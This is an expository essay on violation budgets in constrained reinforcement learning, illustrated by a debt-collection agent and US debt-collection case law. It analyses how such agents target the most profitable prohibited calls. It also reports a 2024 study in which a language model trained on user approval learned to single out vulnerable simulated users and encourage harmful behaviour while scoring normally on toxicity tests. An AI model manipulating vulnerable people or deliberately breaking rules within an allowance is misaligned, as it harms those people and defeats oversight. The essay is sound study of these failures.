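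On unseen test prompts, the average violation among the worst 5 percent of cases was 0.09 with individual limits and 0.31 with an averaged limit. The model with individual limits refused all the unsafe prompts in one test set, but its score for following ordinary instructions fell by 5 percent. Reaching the same refusal rate with an averaged limit lowered that score by 9 percent.

When Hounie and colleagues tightened the averaged limit in a task that involved ranking search results, the largest violations hardly changed. The model satisfied easy cases by an even wider margin and kept failing the hard ones. If some borrowers' instructions are harder for an agent to interpret, cutting the lender's budget from ten to one might likewise improve the agent's conduct mostly toward the borrowers it already treated well.

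The concern about brittleness is still partly right. Hounie and colleagues accept that outliers can make individual limits too strict, and they offer a version that loosens the limit on a difficult example in exchange for a penalty. In a legal setting, that would mean giving less protection to the borrower whose rights are hardest to respect. The paper also does not prove that the limits will hold in new cases. On a second set of safety prompts, about 96 percent of the responses from the model with strict individual limits were harmless, a much higher share than for the averaged versions, but not all of them.

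### Stronger constraints and the individual borrower

Other methods keep a single constraint but replace the average with a stricter measure. The table applies two such measures to three policies that each average ten prohibited calls a month. The last column shows the monthly risk to the worst-off borrower.

| Policy | Chance of more than 20 calls | Average in the worst 5% of months | Highest risk to any borrower |
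|---|---|---|---|
| An independent 0.1% chance for each borrower | about 0.2% | about 17 | 0.1% |
| A 1% chance of calling 1,000 borrowers picked at random | 1% | 200 | 0.1% |
| One call to each of the same ten borrowers every month | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The policy that always calls the same ten borrowers looks best on both measures because its monthly total never varies, but it is the worst of the three for those ten people. Stricter limits on the total protect against bad months without protecting any individual borrower, whose treatment depends on how the agent distributes the calls.

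A chance constraint limits the probability that the total exceeds a threshold. If the lender allows at most a 5 percent chance of more than 20 prohibited calls, all three policies pass, including the one that occasionally makes 1,000. The size of an excess doesn't matter, and McMahan and Zhu show that this gives the agent a bad incentive, because once the total has passed the threshold, further violations don't count against it. An agent that has made 21 prohibited calls by the tenth of the month can make any number more before the month ends.

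A lender could write a separate chance constraint for each borrower, limiting that person's risk of a prohibited call to 0.1 percent a month. This would give each borrower some assurance. But if a breach has a cost of 1 and compliance a cost of 0, the constraint is just a small violation budget for each person. It guarantees that the risk of a breach is low, but not that the lender will comply in every case.

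Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent of months. Unlike a chance constraint, a CVaR limit depends on how bad those outcomes are. A CVaR limit of 20 would rule out the policy that sometimes calls 1,000 borrowers, since its worst 5 percent of months average 200 calls. As the chosen share shrinks toward zero, the CVaR limit approaches a limit on the worst possible month.

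*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR as one setting of a more general method. The method sorts a model's costs from lowest to highest and compares each one with the cost at the same position for a reference model. A weighting determines which positions matter. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the highest costs gives CVaR. In the paper's tests, 97 percent of responses were safe with the CVaR weighting, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 55 percent for the reference model. The CVaR version had a slightly higher average cost than Safe RLHF but much lower costs in the tail. It was also less helpful, although several other weightings were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

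The constraint in that method requires an improvement on the reference model but sets no absolute standard. That improvement would be of little use to a borrower if the agent still broke the law. The constraint also counts the positions where costs fell and ignores any where they rose, so CVaR is certain to improve only if no position with positive weight got worse.

CVaR has a further limitation when every violation has the same cost. Suppose each borrower's cost for the month is 0 or 1, and 0.1 percent of borrowers receive a prohibited call. The average cost among the worst-treated 5 percent is then 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. For any violation rate up to 5 percent, this figure is the ordinary average multiplied by 20, so a CVaR limit across borrowers is equivalent to a smaller budget on the ordinary average and still doesn't protect any particular borrower.

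High-confidence methods address a different uncertainty, whether the developer has estimated the average correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) split their prompts into two sets. They train a model on one set under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit, then use the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. They release the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found". In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, they found no failures.

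This is a useful check because the procedure can end without producing a model. But the 90 percent is the chance that the process avoids releasing a model whose average cost is too high. It doesn't mean that 90 percent of responses are safe, or that any user has a 90 percent chance of a safe one. A model with costs of −10 and 5 on alternate prompts averages −2.5 and could pass easily. The guarantee also depends on people sending the same mix of prompts after release as during testing.

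Rare disasters are hard to detect with such a test. If the lender simulates 100 months of the policy with the unreliable file, there is a 37 percent chance that the file loads every time. The sample then contains no violations and no variation, so the method's t-test gives an upper bound of zero. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues mention as an alternative, doesn't assume a normal distribution and would avoid this mistake. But because the monthly count can reach 10,000, the lender would need more than a million simulated months to estimate the average to within ten calls at 90 percent confidence.

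Stronger constraints have not replaced limits on expected cost. Later in 2026, three of the four people behind the CVaR experiments returned to such a limit, which they described as a soft constraint, in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). Their method steers a finished language model without retraining it. This takes little computation because a constraint on the average reduces to a single penalty weight, which can be found by a simple search on a small set of prompts.

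## Adding up violations across time, people and duties

Violations with the same cost are interchangeable in a sum. In the running example, a prohibited call to one borrower uses as much of the budget as a prohibited call to any other. But some calls bring in more money than others, so an agent that maximizes revenue will use the budget on the prohibited calls that bring in the most.

### Which borrowers get the prohibited calls

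Let xᵢ be the probability that the agent makes a prohibited call to account i this month, gᵢ the extra revenue the call would bring in on average, and qᵢ its cost. The agent's problem is to

maximize Σ gᵢxᵢ

subject to Σ qᵢxᵢ ≤ d, with each xᵢ between 0 and 1.

Suppose account i offers more revenue per unit of cost than account j, but the agent spends some of its budget on j when it could spend more on i. If it moves a small amount ε of budget from j to i, the total cost stays the same and revenue rises by ε(gᵢ/qᵢ − gⱼ/qⱼ), so the original plan was not the best one. Under the best plan, the agent therefore ranks calls by revenue per unit of cost and works down the list until the budget runs out. This assumes that the revenue from one call doesn't depend on the others.

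Suppose a prohibited call to any of five accounts would bring in $400, a call to any of 200 others would bring in $50, and a call to any of the rest would bring in $5. Each such call adds 1 to the cumulative cost, and the budget on expected cumulative cost is 10.

| Accounts | Gain per prohibited call | Prohibited calls a month | Monthly risk to each borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $400 | 5 | 100% |
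| 200 | $50 | 5 | 2.5%, if the agent picks at random |
| 9,795 | $5 | 0 | 0% |

The ten calls bring in $2,250. If the agent gave every borrower the same 0.1 percent risk, it would also make ten prohibited calls on average, but they would bring in only about $61. The lender's compliance rate would be 99.9 percent under both policies, so no one could tell from the rate that five people had no protection at all.

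The ranking changes when a call's cost is its probability of being unlawful. A call worth $100 with a 10 percent chance of being unlawful has a cost of 0.1, so it earns $1,000 per expected violation and ranks above a plainly illegal call worth $400. The agent will also favor calls whose legal risk the lender has underestimated, because a low estimate raises a call's value per expected violation. Even if the estimates are right on average across all calls, the ones the agent selects will tend to be riskier than estimated.

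A prohibited call may be worth $400 because the borrower is hard to reach at other hours, or because an early call frightens the borrower into paying, or because the borrower is confused about the consequences of not paying. If the reason is fear or confusion, the agent has singled out the people who most need the protection. Any feature of the account that predicts payment is enough for the agent to do this, even if it can't recognize fear.

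An experiment with chatbots shows that a model can learn to find such people even when they are rare. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful temptations such as drug use. A few users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and they approved when it encouraged them to give in. The others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage the harmful behavior, while treating everyone else properly. Models trained this way often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and flattery.

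The users were simulated, and their descriptions may have made vulnerability easier to detect than it would be in a loan file. The training also had no cost limit. A budget of ten would have limited how many people the model harmed, but training would still have favored choosing the vulnerable ones.

### When a violation happens

The discount factor γ makes later violations count less. If γ is 0.99 a day, a prohibited call counts as 1 today, about 0.74 after 30 days and about 0.37 after 100 days. A budget of ten therefore allows ten calls today or 27 on day 100. The budget also doesn't limit the total number of calls over a long enough run. One prohibited call every ten days, starting on day 10, has a discounted total of about 9.5, even if the calls never stop.

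The law doesn't discount later violations. A borrower whom the agent calls at a forbidden hour in April has the same right as one it calls in January. Revenue is discounted because money now is worth more than money later, which doesn't justify applying the same factor to violations.

The discounted sum can be read as a real count in one case. If the whole operation has a 1 percent chance of shutting down each day, 0.99ᵗ is the probability that it is still running on day t, and the discounted sum is the expected number of violations before it stops. A lender that chose 0.99 because it made training more stable can't read the sum this way.

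Discounting gives the agent a reason to postpone a call if the lender discounts violations more steeply than revenue. If the same factor applies to both, postponing a call reduces its gain and its cost by the same proportion, so its place in the ranking stays the same.

The running example avoids discounting by using γ = 1 over one month. But if the agent makes ten prohibited calls on January 31 and ten more on February 1, they count toward separate monthly totals. Regulation F's limit on call frequency avoids this problem because it applies to any seven consecutive days.

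### Haviv's example

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it may later reach. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and it lets a computer solve a long problem by working backward from the end. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives an example in which a limit on an expectation breaks this principle.

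*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives an example in which the expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 percent. From the starting state, the process moves with equal probability to a branch where the agent has no choices or to a state y, where it chooses between actions a and b. On the first branch, the process spends 20 percent of its time in bad states. At y, action b earns $20 a step and leads to bad states 10 percent of the time. Action a earns only $10 a step but leads to bad states less often.

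If the agent plans to take b, the expected share is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit, so it must plan to take a. But if the process had started at y, b would have been the best choice, because 0.1 is under the limit and b earns more. At y, the agent has to give up b because of harm on a branch that can no longer happen.

Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit at y. If the agent reaches y with probability p, and the average cost on the other branches is w, the limit that remains at y is

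(d − (1 − p)w) / p.

In this example, the limit at y is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05, or 5 percent, because the other branch uses the rest of the budget. The policy is optimal at y under that limit.

In Haviv's example, heavy costs on one branch tighten the limit on the other. The same formula can also loosen a limit, and it does so by a very large amount when a branch is unlikely. Chong and colleagues give the example of a person who limits the expected share of time spent broke to 30 percent and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, the person is broke less than 30 percent of the time. Because a win is so unlikely, the unused part of the limit becomes an enormous allowance after a win, and the best plan for the winner is to squander the money.

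A debt collector could use a budget in the same way. Suppose prohibited calls are especially profitable in one month out of 100, perhaps because many borrowers have just received a government payment. If the budget allows an average of 10 prohibited calls a month and the agent makes eight in each ordinary month, it can make up to (10 − 0.99 × 8)/0.01 = 208 in the rare month. The borrowers in that month lose protection because the agent treated other people slightly better than the budget required, mostly in months those borrowers never experienced.

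Haviv recommends a limit that holds with probability 1 (an almost-sure constraint). This rules out the lottery winner's plan, but in Haviv's example it leaves no permissible policy, because the process has a 50 percent chance of entering the branch with 20 percent bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only the consequences of decisions that the agent controls. At y, the agent would then face the full limit of 12.5 percent and could take b.

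That is a sensible way to judge a decision at y, but a lender shouldn't use it to excuse harm it could have prevented earlier. If the branch without choices is a careless outside agency that receives half the accounts, the lender chose to hire that agency, so the hiring decision needs its own limit.

### Offsetting bad months with good ones

An agent that learns on the job uses many policies, one for each training episode. Researchers can measure each episode's violation as the expected cost minus the budget, which is negative when the expected cost is below the budget. Many guarantees limit only the sum of these violations, so if each episode is a month, a good month can cancel a bad one.

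Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can have a total violation of zero and still be unsafe in every second episode. Suppose an agent has a budget of ten expected prohibited calls a month, and its policies alternate monthly between 20 and none. The monthly violations are then +10 and −10, which add up to zero over a year. If only the positive violations count, the sum is 60.

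The alternation comes from a common training method in which the algorithm penalizes each unit of cost, raising the penalty when the agent is over budget and lowering it when the agent is under. The policy and the penalty can then oscillate, so that the average of the policies is good but the latest one may not be. In small simulated tasks, Müller and colleagues found that standard algorithms kept accumulating violations when episodes under budget could not offset those over it. They stabilized training by adding terms that discourage extreme policies and penalties, and proved that the average excess per episode then shrinks toward zero.

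Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, improve on this by adding a safety margin. The agent aims well inside the limit early in training, and the margin shrinks as it learns. The total excess stays nearly constant however long training lasts. The agent gives up some reward in return, since the guaranteed bound on its losses during learning grows faster than that of some methods that permit more violations. Zuo and colleagues write that harms in uses such as automated anesthesia cannot be "averaged out".

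Recent work still includes guarantees that allow cancellation. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) first presents one, then modifies its algorithm to obtain a guarantee that doesn't allow it. Yu and colleagues keep every episode within budget, but their agent must start with a policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit. This condition is often easy to meet for a legal prohibition. For example, a collector has a safe policy from the first day if it never calls at a forbidden hour.

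All of these guarantees still limit only the excess over the budget, so they don't protect the ten borrowers whose prohibited calls the budget allows each month.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The length of the period also affects how an agent treats people. In a 2023 study of microloans, Yang and colleagues trained one version of their collection program for the best result on each installment and another for the best result on the whole loan. Compared with the lender's usual practice, the installment version used harsh actions 49 percent less often and the loan version 60 percent less often.

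The installment version generally recommended avoiding harsh actions. The loan version recommended very few actions early, then more and harsher ones in the late stages. It also recovered more money, probably because it accounted for how collection on one installment affected the next.

A total over the whole loan would make the loan version look gentler, which it was on average, but it might not have been gentler for a borrower near the end of a loan. If the lender had set a single budget for harsh actions over the life of the loan, the agent could have saved it for the last installments, where pressure seems to have brought the highest return.

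Yang and colleagues also found that the milder strategies suited borrowers with good socio-economic backgrounds at particular stages of the loan. For other borrowers, the original intense strategy was more effective. Ranking by gain would produce the same pattern, with the harshest treatment going to people who are probably least able to resist it. But the program maximized economic results and had no budget for legal violations, so the study doesn't directly test a constrained agent.

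*Personalizing Debt Collections* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence against assuming that harsher debt collection always recovers more money. It reports that an optimized strategy used 63 percent fewer collection actions and raised the recovery rate by 8 percent, and a field experiment supported the economic results. An agent has no reason to use its violation budget where a breach brings in no extra money.

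### Duties of different weight

So far every violation has broken the same duty. Suppose the agent could also disclose a debt to the borrower's employer, which the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act generally forbids, and that one disclosure would bring in $1,000. If a disclosure counts as 1 against the budget, the same as a call at a prohibited hour, the agent will use its budget on the disclosure before any prohibited call.

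The lender might decide that a disclosure is ten times as serious and give it a cost of 10. The disclosure then earns $100 per unit of cost, which is less than a $400 call but more than a $50 call. The agent therefore spends five units on the $400 calls and the other five on a 50 percent chance of making the disclosure. The lender would have to set the cost above 20 to make the disclosure earn less per unit than a $50 call. That figure depends on how much money the disclosure brings in, not on how badly it would hurt the borrower.

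Separate budgets prevent this exchange. With one limit for calls and another for disclosures, calling at permitted hours can't offset a disclosure to an employer. The standard model allows any number of such limits, but within each budget the agent still chooses the most profitable violations. The allowances also add up. The Thai voice agent described earlier had 35 constraints, so a budget of ten expected violations for each would permit 350 in total.

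Separate budgets also don't settle conflicts between duties. In the CFPB's mortgage example, an eighth call exceeds the limit on call frequency, but another federal rule requires it. If both budgets have room, the agent will break whichever duty costs more money to obey, rather than considering which duty takes priority, as a lawyer would.

### Duties that arise from a breach

Some duties apply only after someone has broken another duty. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it fails, ought to order more medicine next. A debt collector that has told a borrower the wrong balance might have to notify the borrower and correct the record.

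A cost function can include such a duty if the state records the original error. The lender could assign a cost of 1 to the error and another 1 to failing to correct it. A budget for uncorrected errors would have the same defect as a budget for calls. The agent would not correct the errors most expensive to fix, such as those requiring the largest refunds.

A stricter approach is to describe lawful behavior in a formal language and train the agent to satisfy that description. Safe reinforcement learning often uses linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "in the next step". *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) examines which norms this language can capture. Its algorithm uses a logic program to check whether each possible combination of facts about a state breaks a norm, and forbids the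 agent to enter states with combinations that do.

This works for exceptions, for conflicts in which one norm has priority, and for rules that count one thing as another, such as collecting wood as deforestation. It works less well for norms about actions, because different actions can produce the same change of state, so forbidding that change may also forbid an innocent action.

Duties that arise from a breach cause a more basic problem. If the specification demands full compliance, the agent never commits the original breach, so the duty to repair has no effect. If the specification accepts a breach followed by repair, the original duty usually stops constraining the agent, which can commit the breach whenever it is willing to repair it. Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known puzzle in which a person ought not to kill, but ought to kill gently if they do kill. The second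 duty shouldn't make gentle killing permissible.

The researchers tested the problem in a game about a merchant who carries goods to market. The merchant should avoid dangerous areas and, if caught in one, hand its goods to the bandits instead of fighting. Under full compliance, the merchant stayed at home because every route began with a dangerous area. The weaker version let it walk through two dangerous areas, including one it could have avoided. The researchers worked out both paths by hand because the software to enforce the specifications wasn't ready.

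The three had earlier built a tool with Guido Governatori that produced the behavior they wanted. This "normative supervisor" checks the norms before each action and, if no lawful action exists, selects the least bad one. It adds computation while the agent is running, and it cannot plan ahead to avoid situations where every option is unlawful.

Later work returns to encoding norms in the agent's reward. An existing technique, the restraining bolt, gives an agent extra reward whenever it satisfies a specification. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show how this can fail. A conditional norm also counts as satisfied when its condition doesn't apply, so the agent earns the reward for doing nothing. In their example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the extra reward has to exceed about 103 points to stop the merchant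 from taking forbidden wood. But it has to stay below about 60 to stop the merchant from lingering in a dangerous area to collect more rewards for compliance, so no reward can do both.

Their solution is to penalize violations without rewarding compliance, as a cost of 0 or 1 also does. They add a memory of relevant past events to the state, so that a penalty can depend on an earlier breach or a missed deadline. In their case studies, this handled exceptions, deadlines and duties arising from a breach. Reinforcement learning can therefore represent a duty to repair, which a single list of forbidden states cannot do. Choosing the penalties is difficult, and the researchers had to do it by trial and error.

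*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) treats each norm as a separate objective and ranks the norms by priority. An algorithm then calculates penalties large enough that an agent that learns the best policy breaks the norms as little as possible, starting with the most important. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes a test in which a merchant had to reach the market by a deadline and avoid danger, with the deadline taking priority. The merchant entered one dangerous area because it had no other way out, then avoided a second, although going through it would have earned more.

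An agent with a violation budget would have had a reason to enter the second area if it had not used up its budget. The ranked method allows a breach only when a higher duty makes it unavoidable, which is closer to how a conscientious collector would treat the eighth mortgage call. These tests used small grid worlds in which a program could easily tell whether a norm applied. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler have since combined the penalty method with deep learning for more complex environments.

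## Positive budgets and zero budgets

A lender might set a budget of ten prohibited calls a month because it expects about ten calls to go wrong despite its care, perhaps when a data file fails to load. The same budget could also let the agent choose to make ten calls that its own records show are prohibited, because they bring in money. Each call adds 1 to the cumulative cost either way, so the formula doesn't distinguish errors from deliberate violations. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a court can excuse some errors, but it can't excuse a deliberate violation.

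### The bona fide error defense

The U.S. Code's *Civil liability* (2015), 15 U.S.C. 1692k, makes a debt collector who violates the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act liable to the person it wronged for actual damages, up to $1,000 in additional damages, and legal fees. That person doesn't have to prove fault. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ross v. RJM Acquisitions Funding LLC* (2007), Judge Richard Posner wrote that a false statement about a debt violates the Act even if the collector was not negligent.

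The collector can avoid liability under the bona fide error defense in subsection (c) if it shows that the violation was unintentional, resulted from a bona fide error, and happened even though the collector maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Bona Fide Error Defense Applies to Claim* (2025) reports that the defense recently protected a firm accused of overstating the debt on a used car.

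In *Jerman v. Carlisle, McNellie, Rini, Kramer & Ulrich, L.P.A.* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a collector who misreads the Act violates it intentionally if it meant to do the act, even if it believed the act was lawful. A law firm had told a homeowner that it would assume her mortgage debt was valid unless she disputed it in writing. Courts disagreed about whether a collector could require disputes in writing, and the firm argued that any legal mistake it had made was honest. The Court rejected the defense by seven votes to two, relying on the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse. The dissenters pointed out that Congress wrote of an unintentional "violation", not an unintentional act, and inferred that a violation is intentional only if the collector knows its conduct is unlawful. The majority left open whether the defense covers mistakes about state law or other federal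 laws.

A bona fide error is a genuine mistake that is also objectively reasonable. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Edwards v. Niagara Credit Solutions, Inc* (2009), Niagara left over a dozen messages on a borrower's answering machine without disclosing that it was a debt collector, as the Act requires. It deliberately left this out because it feared that a relative or roommate might hear the message, which could break the separate ban on revealing a debt to third parties. The court held that the violation was intentional and that breaking one duty in every message to avoid sometimes breaking another was not a bona fide error. If Niagara couldn't leave a lawful message, it could leave no message at all. An agent with a separate budget for each duty would likewise break one duty to avoid breaking another whenever doing so increased its reward.

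The Supreme Court described the necessary procedures as regular, orderly steps, and its examples include controls that stop employees from contacting people at the wrong time of day. The procedures don't have to be perfect. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ross v. Financial Asset Management Systems, Inc* (2023), a collector kept calling a woman about her husband's debt after she had explained that the phone was hers. Its staff twice failed to mark the number as wrong, and she complained of 12 unwanted calls. The court excused the calls because the company's procedures would have blocked the number if the staff had followed them. She also argued that an error made twice cannot be bona fide, but too late for the court to consider it. The case is therefore weak support for excusing repeated errors, which software tends to make.

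These requirements separate factual or clerical software errors, such as a file that fails to load or a programmer entering the wrong time zone, from errors of law. Congress copied the defense from the Truth in Lending Act, which since 1980 has listed computer malfunctions and programming mistakes as examples of bona fide errors. But if the lender's lawyers misread the debt collection statute and its programmers build that reading into the cost function, *Jerman* rules out the defense, however well they tested the code.

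*Jerman* also limits how far a lender can rely on good faith when it makes a hundred calls with a 10 percent chance of being illegal. If the doubt is about what the Act means, the lender can argue that the calls were lawful, but if it loses, its good faith won't excuse them. It could have asked the CFPB for an advisory opinion first. A collector who follows such an opinion in good faith isn't liable, even if a court later finds the opinion invalid.

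### Penalties that rise with knowledge

Intent also affects the size of the penalty. When a borrower sues a collector, the court considers how often the collector broke the law, and to what extent it did so intentionally, in setting the additional damages. When the CFPB enforces federal consumer financial law, the maximum penalty depends on the violator's state of mind under 12 U.S.C. 5565(c) (*Relief available*).

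| Violation | Original maximum per day | Current maximum per day |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | $5,000 | $7,217 |
| Reckless | $25,000 | $36,083 |
| Knowing | $1,000,000 | $1,443,275 |

The current figures come from the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Inflation Adjustments* (2025). They did not change in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data needed for an update, as White House budget director Russell Vought explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026). The amounts are maximums, and the CFPB or the court must also consider factors such as good faith, the gravity of the violation and the collector's history.

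The running example gives knowing and ordinary violations the same cost of 1, even though the maximum penalty for a knowing violation is 200 times as high. A lender could give knowing violations a cost of 200, but that would treat the penalty as a price, which raises separate problems.

### An agent that plans up to its budget

Suppose the lender's agent calls a borrower at 9 a.m., although its records show that she asked for no calls before noon. The call was worth $400 and kept the agent within its budget. None of these court decisions involved a learning agent, but Niagara's case is a close parallel and suggests that the lender would have no defense.

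Niagara's liability didn't depend on anyone singling out Brenda Edwards. The company had adopted a policy that broke the Act in its normal operation, and the court treated the resulting violations as intentional. The lender's best argument on intent is that a program, rather than anyone at the company, decided to call this borrower, and a program may have no intentions that a court would recognize. But the lender likewise approved a plan that includes prohibited calls, and it chose an algorithm that will make them if they are profitable.

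There was also no error, since the records were right, the agent read them correctly, and the call was among the most profitable the budget allowed. The budget is also not a procedure for avoiding prohibited calls, because the agent treats it as an allowance for making them. The defense fails if any one of the three requirements is unmet, and the lender probably meets none of them.

The budget might even make the lender's position worse. It is written proof that the lender expected prohibited calls, and the agent's log would show a cost of 1 for each one. The CFPB could use both as evidence that the lender knowingly broke the law.

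### The case for tolerating errors

The lender has a much stronger case if its budget covers only errors. Every large firm foresees some errors and at some point stops adding checks, even though it could always pay for more.

In the Seventh Circuit's *Hyman v. Tate* (2004), the collection agency Tate & Kirlin sent a letter to a woman who had filed for bankruptcy. The agency relied on the referring bank to hold back accounts in bankruptcy, and it closed any it later discovered. By its own evidence, only one in 10,000 of the accounts it received turned out to be in bankruptcy. Ordering a credit report on every account would have cost about $1.5 million a year. The court accepted the defense. Posner explained such results economically in his 2007 opinion, saying that the defense forgives mistakes when avoiding them would cost far more than the harm they do. He added that "reasonable" procedures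 don't have to use the latest technology.

To write this reasoning as a formula, let e(m) be the expected number of errors after the firm spends m dollars on prevention, and let h be the harm from each error. The total m + h·e(m) is usually lowest where another dollar of spending would prevent exactly a dollar of harm, and e(m) is generally still above zero there. A manager who chooses m has therefore also chosen an expected number of unlawful letters, and could state that number explicitly as d. On this view, Tate & Kirlin's letters and the lender's ten calls differ only in number.

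The two cases also differ in what the collector does once it knows the facts. Tate & Kirlin didn't know which of its letters were unlawful, and when Hyman telephoned, it removed her account from collection within a minute. The lender's agent knows that the nine o'clock call is prohibited and makes it anyway. To avoid its violations, Tate & Kirlin would have had to buy information about every account, while the agent only has to forgo $400. If forgone profit counted as a cost of avoiding a violation, the defense would excuse any violation that was profitable enough.

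Many cases fall between these two. Suppose a borrower leaves a garbled voicemail, and the agent estimates a 10 percent chance that she asked for no calls before noon. The agent could wait until noon or ask her in writing with little effort, so a call at nine is hard to defend as reasonable. A court might find the call reckless, which would raise the maximum penalty fivefold. Both the size of the risk and how easily the collector could have removed the doubt matter. As automated checks become cheaper, fewer of the remaining errors will be excusable.

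Even a budget that covers only errors doesn't make those errors lawful, because the defense doesn't depend on a permitted number. A lender that makes fifteen errors a month despite reasonable procedures may have a defense for all of them, while one that makes ten but has ignored a cheap fix may have none. The Seventh Circuit treated the 0.01 percent in *Hyman* as evidence that the agency could reasonably rely on the bank, not as a permitted error rate. The figure also leaves out bankruptcies the agency never heard about. The Ninth Circuit has been stricter about such reliance. In *Urbina v. National Business Factors* (2020), which FindLaw reproduces, it held that a collector can't escape liability by making its clients promise accurate information and asking them to report mistakes.

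A lender can still use an expected number of errors as an internal target and look for a fault when the rate exceeds it. But counting errors and deliberate violations against the same budget is dangerous. Suppose faults cause an average of four of the ten prohibited calls the budget allows each month. The agent can then make the other six knowingly. With the gains from the earlier example, it would choose the five worth $400 and one worth $50. If the lender repairs its data and cuts the errors to one, the agent adds three more deliberate calls at $50 each. Borrowers still receive an average of ten prohibited calls a month, and the lender's revenue rises by $150.

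The lender could avoid this by assigning a cost only to calls that its records show are prohibited, allowing none of those, and tracking errors separately. It would then have an incentive to keep poor records, so it would also need to make sure that the agent records what borrowers tell it. In its 2023 decision, the Seventh Circuit described an earlier case in which a collector had stopped checking its fax inbox while its system kept confirming receipt. The court had held that this was not a reasonable procedure.

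### A budget of zero

To allow no violations, the lender sets d to zero. Let C be the total cost of a run, and suppose no cost is negative.

1. Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ 1/n) ≤ n·E[C] for every whole number n from 1 up.
2. If E[C] = 0, every one of these probabilities is therefore 0.
3. Whenever C is above 0, it is at least 1/n for some n, so P(C > 0) is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is 0.

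With costs of 0 and 1, the case n = 1 is enough, because the total can't lie between 0 and 1. Conversely, if with probability 1 there are no violations, the expected total is zero. Per-case compliance is therefore a special case of the formula, as long as every breach has a positive cost. The proof fails if costs can be negative, which is why Peng and colleagues count only positive costs.

Several problems with positive budgets disappear when the budget is zero. The agent has no allowance to use on the most profitable borrowers or to save for a rare month. Discounting and the relative weights of different duties make no difference, because any violation still has a positive cost. A limit on the average also becomes as strict as a limit on every run. McMahan and Zhu point out that avoiding dangerous states is a special case of both an expectation constraint and an anytime constraint, with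 costs of 0 or 1 and a budget of zero.

### What a zero budget costs

A policy is strictly feasible if its expected cost is below the limit. A policy that never makes a prohibited call meets a budget of ten with a margin of ten, but no policy can be strictly feasible under a budget of zero, because cost can't be negative. Guarantees that depend on a margin then no longer hold. For example, the learning algorithm of Yu and colleagues has to start from a policy known to be below the limit, and Zuo and colleagues' agent aims for a point inside the limit.

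Spare room matters because it caps the multiplier λ, the price per unit of cost that corresponds to a budget. Write R(π) and C(π) for the expected reward and expected cost of a policy π, and V for the best reward possible within the budget. A multiplier is valid if V is also the highest value of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) over all policies, including those that exceed the budget. If some policy π₀ has an expected cost of d − ξ, its score can't be higher than V, so R(π₀) + λξ ≤ V and

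λ ≤ (V − R(π₀)) / ξ.

In the earlier example, ten prohibited calls bring in $2,250 more than making none, so λ is at most $2,250/10 = $225. The actual multiplier is $50, the gain from the next call on the agent's list. With a budget of zero, ξ is zero for every policy that qualifies, so the inequality gives no upper bound on λ.

A finite multiplier λ still exists if the problem has finitely many states, actions and steps and at least one policy complies. For any fixed λ, one of the finitely many deterministic policies is optimal. If λ is at least (R(π) − V)/C(π) for every deterministic policy π that risks a violation, none of those policies can score higher than V, the score of the best compliant policy. In the example, a multiplier of $400 is enough, and any multiplier above $400 makes the agent stop.

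Every higher multiplier is also valid, because it lowers the score of policies that risk a violation and leaves the others unchanged. Valid multipliers therefore have no upper limit. This is a problem for the common training method that adjusts the multiplier as the agent learns. An agent can't be under a budget of zero, so the multiplier can never fall, and each error raises it.

The lowest valid price can also be very large. If an act earns $400 and has a one-in-a-million chance of being a violation, the price has to be at least $400 million. With infinitely many options, there may be no valid finite price. Suppose the agent can choose any violation risk x from 0 to 1 and earns 100√x dollars. At a price λ of $50 or more, its best choice is x = (50/λ)², which shrinks as the price rises but never reaches zero.

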